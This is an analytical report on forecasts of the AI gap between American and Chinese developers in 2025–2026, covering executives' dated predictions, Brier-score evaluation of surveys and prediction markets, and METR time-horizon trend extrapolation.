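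The technology commentator Cyber Zen Heart tried to estimate the lead from Anthropic's price list. The company had added a more expensive tier above its Opus models, which the commentator took as a sign of a large jump in ability. Price is a rough guide to ability, because a bigger model also costs more to run.

Chinese developers sounded more confident, though not uniformly. When DeepSeek released V4 in April, it conceded a gap of three to six months, according to The Cipher Brief. That was more than the two months implied by the benchmarks it had selected, and less than CAISI's eight. A company trying to win customers has little reason to exaggerate its lag, so the concession is stronger evidence that a gap existed than that the gap was six months or less. Z.ai's co-founder Jie Tang, by contrast, publicly promised that a Chinese model would match Mythos before the end of the year.

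Chinese officials were slower to comment. In April, The New York Times, quoted by ASIS International, found no major public statement on Mythos from Beijing. By September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had named Claude and GPT in an article as examples of AI that could help attackers find and exploit security flaws. Like the American threat assessments, the article describes the other side's AI as a danger but does not estimate the size of the lead.

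## Dated predictions by company heads and officials

Company heads and politicians put numbers on the American lead far more readily than intelligence agencies do. They usually do it in a sentence or two, in an interview or on a conference stage, and journalists then repeat the number for months. These are the best-known estimates from 2025 and 2026:

| Speaker | Date | Claim | Interest at stake |
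|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks, White House AI adviser | 10 June 2025 | "Maybe they're 3-6 months" behind | Opposed heavy regulation and strict chip controls |
| Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia | September 2025 | "nanoseconds behind us" | Wants to sell chips to China |
| Jensen Huang | 3 December 2025 | American models are "probably, call it, six months ahead" | The same |
| Justin Lin, head of Alibaba's Qwen models | January 2026 | Under 20% chance that a Chinese company surpasses OpenAI or Anthropic in three to five years | Alibaba sells AI and needs chips |
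| Donald Trump | 16 and 21 January 2026 | Leading China "by a lot" | Credit for his own record |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | 20 January 2026 | Chinese models are six months behind | Competes with Chinese developers |
| Matt Sheehan, Carnegie Endowment | 21 January 2026 | A Chinese company matches the best new American model in roughly six to 18 months | No obvious commercial interest |
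| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 5 May 2026 | Chinese models are six to 12 months behind Anthropic's | Seeks tighter chip controls and sells competing models |
| David Sacks, by then out of the White House | 8 June 2026 | "only six to nine months ahead" | Opposed an approval agency for AI |

Sacks gave the first estimate at an Amazon cloud conference, according to Alper's *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says* (2025), and the second on television, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. Sheehan answered PolitiFact by email. Hassabis's figure is PolitiFact's paraphrase, and Lin's comes from a summary in The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*.

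The speakers estimated different things. Sacks, Hassabis and Amodei gave a calendar lag. Sheehan gave a catch-up time, the time a Chinese company needs to match a new American model. Lin gave the odds of overtaking, which can be low even when the lag is short. At the same Beijing conference as Lin, Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, called three to five years a realistic time for China to catch up. His estimate is compatible with Hassabis's six-month lag, because a follower can stay six months behind for five years.

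On a podcast transcribed by The Singju Post, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said China was "nanoseconds" behind. He was dismissing claims that China could never build AI chips, could not manufacture and was two or three years behind. The remark has since been taken out of context, but it was at least as much about chips and industry as about AI models. In November 2025 he told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race". Later that day he sent Axios a statement for *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025), saying that China was "nanoseconds behind America in AI".

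A month later, in December, Huang was much more specific. In the transcript of CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), he puts American models six months ahead and American chips "generations ahead", with China well ahead in energy and open-source models. This contradicts his earlier claim that China was nanoseconds behind in chips, and the counts of Huawei's and Nvidia's output support the December claim.

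The White House similarly clarified that Sacks's first estimate covered only AI models and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*.

### Predictions of a Chinese Mythos

Most of these statements are too vague to score. The launch of Mythos Preview in April 2026 gave forecasters a more definite target, and by the end of June four public figures had predicted when China would have a comparable model.

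Amodei was speaking at an Anthropic event for the finance industry. Mythos had found tens of thousands of software flaws that Anthropic was keeping secret because developers had fixed only a small fraction of them. It had found almost 300 in the Firefox browser alone, compared with about 30 for the previous model, according to American Banker's *Mythos is 'very high risk'*. Amodei reasoned that because Chinese models were six to 12 months behind, defenders had "roughly that amount of time" to make repairs. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities* reported him adding that the Chinese models "will catch up by that time". Counted from the speech, that period ends between 5 November 2026 and 5 May 2027.

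Amodei's range of 6 to 12 months treats a lag as a catch-up time, although Anthropic had just covered part of that distance unusually fast. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* uses Anthropic's chart of ECI scores to estimate a gain of about 8 points in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Earlier models had taken about six months to gain that much. A Chinese developer improving at Anthropic's old pace would therefore need about four months more than the lag, or 10 to 16 months in total. It still made sense for a bank to plan for the early end of Amodei's range, because fixing a flaw too early costs much less than fixing it too late.

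Sacks made a vaguer prediction on 11 May, when he said that Chinese models, among others, would have "advanced cyber capabilities" within "the next six months or so", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground*.

The other two forecasts came from an exchange on X in June. Elon Musk wrote that China would have a model in the class of Anthropic's Fable 5 in "Probably Q1", and Jie Tang of Z.ai replied that it "won't take that long", according to Tom's Hardware's *CEO of Chinese Anthropic rival tells Elon Musk*. ChinaTalk described Tang's reply as a forecast that China would match Mythos before the end of 2026. Tang did not give a date in the reply, but the deadline is a fair inference because anything sooner than the first quarter of 2027 falls in 2026.

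The target also differs. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two configurations of a model newer than Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026), so someone could be right about Mythos Preview and wrong about Fable 5. Anthropic first offered a Mythos-class model to the public on 9 June (Nolan, 2026).

### What counts as a match

Within three months of Mythos Preview's launch, people were claiming that rivals had caught up. In June, The Wall Street Journal ran a headline saying that China had matched Anthropic in cybersecurity, because security researchers thought Z.ai's GLM-5.2 could find bugs as well as the latest American models. ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese and Japanese companies launch AI models* (2026) reports that in the same month a Chinese company claimed its cybersecurity model was as powerful as Mythos and Fable 5, and Japan's Sakana AI said the same of its Fugu model. Judged only by the Chinese developer's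 claim, China caught up more than four months before Amodei's window opened.

In *WSJ Article Claiming China Has Matched Anthropic Is Obvious Nonsense*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that many models can identify a flaw if someone points them at the right code. He argued that Mythos is special because it finds flaws by itself, at scale, and then combines several unrelated ones into a working attack. Tests by CAISI and AISI support him about GLM-5.2, which was only about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, a much weaker model than Mythos.

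In August, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing working attacks in a comparison by Anthropic. This was four months after Mythos Preview's launch and almost three months before the start of the window Amodei predicted. Mowshowitz's standard is stricter, and nobody has published evidence that a Chinese model meets it. GLM-5.3 failed most of the multi-stage attacks in Irregular's tests.

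General ability is harder still to judge. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from 3 December, puts China about six to seven months behind. That would put China's best models level with those American companies were selling in May, such as GPT-5.5, which is about three points below the usual ECI estimate for Mythos Preview. China's best models would therefore be slightly less capable than Mythos Preview. But a difference this small means little, because Anthropic's chart uses a private version of the index that includes internal benchmarks. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) the day after publication to avoid confusion between the two versions.

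On this evidence, the forecasts stood as follows on 5 December 2026:

| Forecaster | Target | Due | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks | "advanced cyber capabilities" | About 11 November 2026 | Right, with GLM-5.3 in August |
| Amodei | Chinese models catch up with Anthropic's | 5 November 2026 to 5 May 2027 | Nearly met early for writing attacks, otherwise open |
| Tang | A model in the class of Fable 5 | End of 2026 (inferred) | No established match, with less than four weeks left |
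| Musk | A model in the class of Fable 5 | January to March 2027 | Not yet due |

Sacks did best partly because his target was the easiest to hit. Almost any strong hacking model would have met it.

Tang can cite individual tests on which GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 beat Fable 5, but neither model did as well across a wider range of tests. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is delayed, so Tang's forecast will probably fail unless another Chinese developer releases a much stronger model in December.

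Newer American models do not affect the scoring, because the targets were fixed in spring and early summer, but unreleased Chinese models could. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that China may well have very good models in private. If so, one of these forecasts may already have come true without outsiders knowing.

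### Whether the estimates follow the speakers' interests

The speakers' interests might seem to explain every prediction on the list. A chip seller would want people to think export controls have failed, a company seeking controls would want them to worry, an official would want to defend a policy, and a laboratory raising money would want to look close to the frontier.

Huang is the usual example, and Nolan (2025) noted in *Is China about to win the AI race* that he might have a vested interest. When the podcast's interviewer put this to him, Huang replied that wanting American industry to grow "doesn't make me wrong". That is a fair point, so his claims should be compared with the measurements. His "nanoseconds" remark in September suited Nvidia and was far from any of them. In December, when Nvidia wanted to sell to China just as much, he put the gap in AI models at six months, the same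 as Hassabis's estimate and close to Epoch AI's seven-month average.

Every other estimate in the table that is given in months also overlaps the range of four to 14 months that Epoch AI has measured since 2023. The claims that suit their speakers best have no number, such as "nanoseconds" and "by a lot". Anyone can check an estimate in months against a public index, which may be why most speakers who give one stay close to the index.

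Sacks used different numbers to argue for much the same policy. In June 2025 he warned that too much regulation could damage American innovation and blamed strict export rules for helping Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up*. He later backed the decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). By June 2026 his estimate of the lead had grown to six to nine months, and he said that "every month counts" and that an "FDA for AI", modelled on the American drug regulator, could lose the race. A shorter lead would have supported that argument better, but his range matched CAISI's estimate of eight months from the month before, so his politics show much more in his policy conclusion than in his estimate.

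Trump and Sacks both defended the same administration but described the US lead differently. On 21 January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Trump said that the United States led China by a lot. At the same event, Sacks said only that the United States was still in the lead and that China had other advantages, including power generation.

Anthropic's interest could push the estimate in either direction, since a short lag makes tighter controls look urgent and a long one suggests that controls work. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* quotes Amodei's call in September for a lead "as large as possible", which is consistent with both arguments. One Chinese commentator, whom ChinaTalk translated in April, saw the claim that hostile countries were six months to a year behind as a sales pitch that would frighten companies into paying for Mythos as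 protection. Because Anthropic's interest could explain either a short or a long estimate, it doesn't help much in judging this one.

A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its beliefs than what it says. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control. Both decisions presumably cost Anthropic revenue, although Amodei was defending the company's record when he described them. Ding argues in ChinAI that Anthropic treats its views on China as dogma. If he is right, conviction could bias Amodei's estimates as much as profit could.

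Another of Amodei's estimates does favor Anthropic's commercial interests. At the same event in May, he said that other AI companies were about three months behind Anthropic. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5, which slightly outscored Mythos Preview on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks. Amodei could still defend the figure because GPT-5.5 had not caught up by Mowshowitz's stricter standard, but it would have misled a customer comparing the two products.

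The pattern fails most clearly in China. In January 2026, Zhipu (since renamed Z.ai) and MiniMax together raised more than a billion dollars on the Hong Kong stock market. That week, Tang warned that the gap with the United States might be widening, and Lin gave his odds of less than 20%. Executives at the conference blamed American export controls and a shortage of computing power, so they may have hoped to persuade Beijing to help them get more chips, but it was an odd message for investors. By June, Tang was telling Musk that China would need less time than Musk thought. Z.ai needed money in both months, so fundraising cannot explain the change. Better models might explain it, since the company released GLM-5.2 in June.

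Newspaper owners can also have an interest in how the gap is reported. The South China Morning Post wrote in July that the American lead had seemingly shrunk "from months to weeks" after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba (Chow, 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*). The article discloses that Alibaba owns the paper. But Axios, which Alibaba does not own, described Kimi K3 in almost as dramatic terms that month, and the Artificial Analysis index did put that model only five to seven weeks behind the closest American models.

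Officials can also define winning the race by something other than capability. In September 2025 the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said that for winning, "the metric is market share", meaning how much of the world uses American chips, models and applications. By that measure, the United States could lead by a year in capability and still lose if other countries preferred free Chinese models. There is no easy way to calculate that share, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), so it would also be harder to catch an official exaggerating.

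## How surveys and forecasting tournaments on AI have performed

Surveys and forecasting tournaments ask many people the same precisely worded question and record each person's numerical answer, so anyone can check it later. Executives and officials, by contrast, pick their own questions and rarely give odds. Forecasters have answered hundreds of questions about AI test scores, company revenues and the arrival of human-level machines, but far fewer about when one country or company will catch up with another.

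### Surveys, tournaments, platforms and markets

The oldest method is to survey AI researchers. They know the technology, but most have no practice in forecasting, and people who expect a field to succeed are more likely to join it. Tournaments add *superforecasters*, generalists who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. The largest tournament covering AI is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The XPT had 169 superforecasters and specialists debate each other to see whether either group could persuade the other.

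The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers a new set of questions roughly every month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

Anyone can forecast on platforms such as Metaculus, which publish a crowd forecast that changes with the news. In a *prediction market*, traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. If the payout is a dollar, a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. Traders make money by being accurate. But in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that a bet on a distant event ties up money for years, and that a rich trader with a stake in AI companies could move the price in a market with few participants.

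### How a forecast is scored

In October 2024 the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a forecasting platform that works with parts of the US government, asked whether a Chinese model would enter the top three of the Arena leaderboard within 12 months (*In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model built by a Chinese organization…*, 2024). The final crowd forecast from its 88 forecasters was 30%. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third on 23 January 2025, so the answer was yes.

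The usual measure of such a forecast is the *Brier score*, the squared distance between the probability and the result:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The crowd scored (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible score, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, so the crowd did worse on this question than a coin would have. In November 2024 the consensus had been only 24%, and one participant had said 4%, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2024). Those forecasts score 0.58 and 0.92. (Some sites add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles all these numbers.)

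Forecasters get their lowest (best) expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 30% expects to score 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21 by saying 30%, 0.25 by saying 50%, and 0.30 by saying 0%.

A score of 0.49 doesn't show that 30% was a bad forecast, because events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten. Judging a forecaster's probabilities takes many questions. A forecaster is *well calibrated* if the events they rate at 30% happen about 30% of the time.

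### Test scores rose faster than forecasters expected

Early forecasts of AI progress performed poorly. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt paid for forecasts on two new benchmarks through Hypermind, a forecasting company. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best model at the time scored 7%. The median forecast was about 13% for June 2022 and 52% for 2025. A Google model reached 50.3% by June 2022, about three years ahead of the forecast. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, forecasters expected the top score to rise from 44% to 57% in the first year, but it reached 68%.

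In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt writes that these results fell in the far tail of the forecasters' distributions, and that AI experts, including Steinhardt, also guessed too low. The forecasts may have been off partly because participants put in too little effort. The prize money was $5,000 per benchmark, spread over four yearly questions and 60 to 70 participants, or less than $20 each per question. Participants could also have used the precedent of Lambada, an earlier language test on which scores rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, which is mentioned in the discussion of *AI forecasting one year in*.

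Low effort is a less convincing excuse for the XPT, whose participants spent months on the exercise. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The four about AI performance all came out higher or sooner than most participants expected:

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
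| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists' AI forecasts were less wrong, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The four AI results are also not independent, since anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to get all four wrong.

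Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no sign that the median beat the trend rule. An official relying on such forecasts should therefore use a group's median rather than a favourite expert, and ask why it differs from the trend.

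The newer panel has made the same kind of error. In late 2025, the median LEAP expert expected the best score on the hardest problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. This may be less than five years' worth of progress, because the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had together already solved three.

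In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest time horizon that any model would reach on software tasks by the end of the year, at 80% success instead of the usual 50%. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the testing organisation METR measured Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. The experts' median would be too low if the record rose by more than about 20 minutes in the remaining seven months.

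Experts can also disagree widely around a median. In August and September 2025 the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous, hard mathematics problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) puts the median at 60% by 2040, and AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* gives 20% by 2030. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts put the chance for 2040 at 81% and another quarter put it at 30%. If AI does this by 2040, the first group will have a Brier score of 0.04 and the second 0.49.

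### The 2025 survey: tests about right, revenue far too low

One group did well on test scores. At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people about the year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results:

| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
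| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

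Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, so they were not typical forecasters, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Such a group is less likely to guess low, though respondents who expected slower progress overall did just as well on the benchmarks. Some respondents also had newer information than others. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) notes that OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and that model alone raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%.

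Among the tests, respondents' forecasts were least accurate on hacking, the ability that governments watch most closely in rivals. Epoch AI suggests that some respondents ignored the existing trend, while others thought developers would avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny. The second reason matters when estimating a rival's capabilities, because a forecaster who correctly predicts what a developer can do can still be wrong about the scores it will publish.

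Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise the official risk level of its models. They gave 60% for hacking, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, and OpenAI raised all three. Their Brier scores were 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26, which is no better than guessing 50% each time. The same people had forecast test scores fairly accurately, so skill at forecasting test scores doesn't guarantee skill at forecasting risk levels, though three questions about one company are a small sample.

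Many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple each year. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, but even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. A participant writing in Planned Obsolescence had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

There is some evidence that forecasters are too optimistic about developments that depend on factories, customers or the public. XPT participants expected direct air capture to remove 0.32 (superforecasters) or 0.60 (experts) million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. These questions concern other technologies, so they are weak evidence about how forecasters will do on robots or AI chips. Among AI forecasts, State of AI Report predicted that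 a major retailer would make over 5% of its online sales through AI agents, and its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) grades that prediction as a miss. But the 2025 survey's forecast of revenue, which is also a measure of adoption, was too low by almost half.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, by Javier Prieto, reports that Metaculus analysed its 152 settled AI questions and found that its crowd's forecasts were clearly better than chance but worse than those on the site's other subjects.

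### Dates for human-level AI

The best-known survey forecasts concern events that haven't happened. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for a 50% chance of *high-level machine intelligence*, meaning machines that outperform people at every task, was 2047, down from 2060 in a similar survey a year earlier. The 2023 respondents' median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, although the two questions sound almost the same. Automating all work, however, also requires employers to adopt the machines.

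Other groups' forecasts have moved in the same direction. In 2020, the Metaculus crowd expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in about 2070. By early 2026 its forecast was about 2033, under a definition that is easier to meet than most. In LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, both assuming AGI arrives this century. LEAP uses a stricter definition than Metaculus, under which a system must beat nine out of ten professionals on most of their non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost, and most of the panel must agree that such a system exists.

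The panel's newest survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), ran from 19 May to 10 June and asked about harm from AI. Experts and superforecasters thought a major AI-driven disaster was more likely than not by 2050, but nobody will be able to score that forecast for a long time.

In 2023–24, well-known individual forecasters moved their predicted dates for AGI earlier, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026). They mostly moved them later in 2025, then earlier again in the first months of 2026.

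RAND's review, which language models drafted under its researchers' direction, gives several reasons for caution about predicted dates for AGI. AGI hasn't arrived, so no forecast of it has been scored. Forecasters who do well on short, precise questions may do badly on long, vague ones. AI researchers know the subject and superforecasters know forecasting, but there is no evidence for how much weight to give each group. The review also cites an older analysis of 95 predictions, in which experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failed predictions.

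The review therefore rates the robustness of specific dates as low, but that of the general shift towards earlier dates as high, because surveys, markets and models based on computing power all moved the same way. These ratings describe how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurate they have proved. Their independence is also doubtful, since Sarma and colleagues observe that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

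### Few settled questions concern rivals

There is much less evidence on who is ahead. Besides the RAND question about Arena's top three, two settled questions were directly about China. On Metaculus, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?*, and *Will a Chinese firm make a large order…* (Metaculus, 2024) asked about a purchase of American or allied AI chips before 2027. *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first as of 14 November 2025* (Good Judgment Open, 2024) asked which company would lead Arena.

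| Source | What happened | Forecasters | Last probability given to it | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Chinese model entered Arena's top three | 88 | 30% | 0.49 |
| dschwarz and will_aldred | China had a frontier AI lab | 136 | 83% | 0.03 |
| Metaculus | Chinese firm placed a large chip order | 29 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Good Judgment Open | Google ranked first | 67 | 93% | 0.005 |

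The three Chinese questions average 0.26, again about the same as guessing 50% each time. This is weak evidence that crowds underestimate China, because a question of the form "will this happen before 2027?" can settle as yes on any day but as no only at the deadline. All three settled early, so the sample leans towards things that did happen. Forecasters who doubted other Chinese advances may turn out to be right, but the scores won't reflect that until those questions reach their deadlines.

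The final forecast of 93% for Google is weak evidence of foresight, because it mostly reflects who was ahead in the last week. When the question opened in December 2024, OpenAI was first, and forecasters could keep revising for 11 months. Google already led on 10 November, four days before the deadline, according to Good Judgment Open's question for the following year (2025). An official needs to know how accurate the crowd was a year earlier.

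The same problem affects Polymarket's *Will a Chinese AI model become #1 by June 30?*, because predicting the leader six weeks ahead is not hard. Traders gave China about a 2% chance in mid-May 2026. They were almost certainly right, since the State of AI Report's review of the year credits a Chinese developer only with first place on Arena's separate web programming board, in July.

The State of AI Report counts that July result, by Kimi K3, as a hit for its 2025 prediction that a Chinese lab would overtake the Americans on "a major leaderboard". The same prediction about the overall ranking would have been wrong. The report has graded 69 of its predictions since 2018 and counts 33 as hits, but it gives no probabilities, so its record doesn't distinguish bold predictions from safe ones.

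Wording caused more trouble in Manifold's *Will China develop domestic GPU with comparable performance to NVIDIA H100*, a play-money market with 22 traders. Its creator indicated in December 2025 that a Huawei announcement would resolve it as yes, but it resolved as no on 2 January.

There are too few cases to tell how well crowds predict a rival's progress, and their record on AI in general applies only in part. If forecasters underestimate the leader and the follower by the same amount, the errors cancel and they can still forecast the gap between the two correctly. Nothing offsets the error in a forecast of how long the follower will take to match an existing model, because that target is fixed. If the follower needs 12 more points, a forecaster who expects it to gain 1 point a month will predict 12 months, but at 1.5 points a month it will take eight. Forecasters have underestimated test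 scores more often than they have overestimated them, so their dates for a rival matching a given model are more likely to be too late than too early, at least for skills that tests capture well.

More results are due, some of them not for years. Struct's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?*, which tracks another Polymarket contract, showed an 8% chance in May 2026, and that contract closes at the end of this month. Metaculus' *Chinese AI Chips* (2023), a tournament of 27 questions, runs until 2033. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* asked how concentrated the most advanced capabilities will be in 2035. More than 65% of respondents said a major open-source release would spread those capabilities, and more than 60% said a government takeover of a leading lab would concentrate them.

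Answers of that kind are closer to what RAND calls for in its review. RAND argues that officials make little use of forecasts partly because a bare probability doesn't tell them what their own choices would change. It would be more useful to ask forecasters when a Chinese developer will match a named American model if the November 2026 limits on rented chips stay in force, and when it will do so if Washington lifts them. Only the forecast whose condition came true could be scored, but officials could see from the difference between the two how much forecasters think the limits matter.

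## How trend lines and scenarios have performed

Individual forecasters in the XPT did not beat a rule that just extended the current trend. Trend lines are also quick to draw and easy to check, so many forecasts of AI progress consist of a straight line and an argument about its slope. Scenarios add an account of what companies and governments will do as AI advances.

### How METR measures task length

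The line that forecasters extend most often is METR's time horizon. METR pays programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to attempt a set of tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the task length at which p equals one half.

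A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these human times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the project. A model's success rate also varies among tasks of similar length, so it doesn't solve every two-hour task half the time. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always solved about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

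The measurements become less reliable as the tasks get longer. In January 2026 METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, and METR (2026) estimated the times for the others. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving little evidence of where its ability ended. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate of the model's horizon had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

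The slope of METR's trend line is more trustworthy than any single point on it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results while allowing for errors in the human task times. An error as large as the usual difference between two people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. If every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, the whole line moves up but its slope stays the same. The slope could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

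### From a doubling time to a date

In March 2025 METR estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The larger set of tasks left that figure alone but made recent progress look faster:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

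Both columns cover much the same models. On the new tasks, the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. People also confuse the periods that the doubling times cover. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months as the doubling time on the original plot, but that is close to METR's later figure for models since 2023.

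To turn a doubling time d into a date, a forecaster counts the doublings between today's horizon h and a target H:

time needed = d × log₂(H / h)

Take a target of 160 hours, or four working weeks. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, that is log₂(160/12), or about 3.7 doublings. The same calculation from the two ends of its confidence interval gives very different dates:

| Doubling time | Starting from 5 hours | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 66 hours |
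|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | October 2028 | February 2028 | October 2026 |
| 131 days | November 2027 | June 2027 | July 2026 |
| 89 days | April 2027 | January 2027 | May 2026 |

Replacing the slowest doubling time with the fastest brings the middle date forward by 13 months. The choice of doubling time matters just as much for estimates of a rival's lag. A rival whose best model has a quarter of the leader's horizon is two doublings behind, which is 13 months at the slow pace and 6 at the fast one.

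Equal numbers of doublings in time horizon may not represent equal amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the growth from GPT-4's horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023 to o1's 40 minutes in December 2024 was within this easier range. But that can't explain the more recent growth, which was all above 30 minutes. The best horizon rose from about one hour in February 2025 to 12 hours a year later, doubling roughly every 97 days.

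### What the line of 2025 predicted

A forecast made in March 2025 using the seven-month doubling time would have started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of about an hour and predicted 3.4 hours for February 2026 and about 10 hours for early December 2026. Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours exceeded the December forecast ten months early, and even the bottom of its confidence interval was above the February forecast. METR had already seen signs in 2025 that the doubling time had shortened to four months. Using four months instead gives about 7 hours for February 2026, which is within Opus 4.6's confidence interval, and about 40 hours for December.

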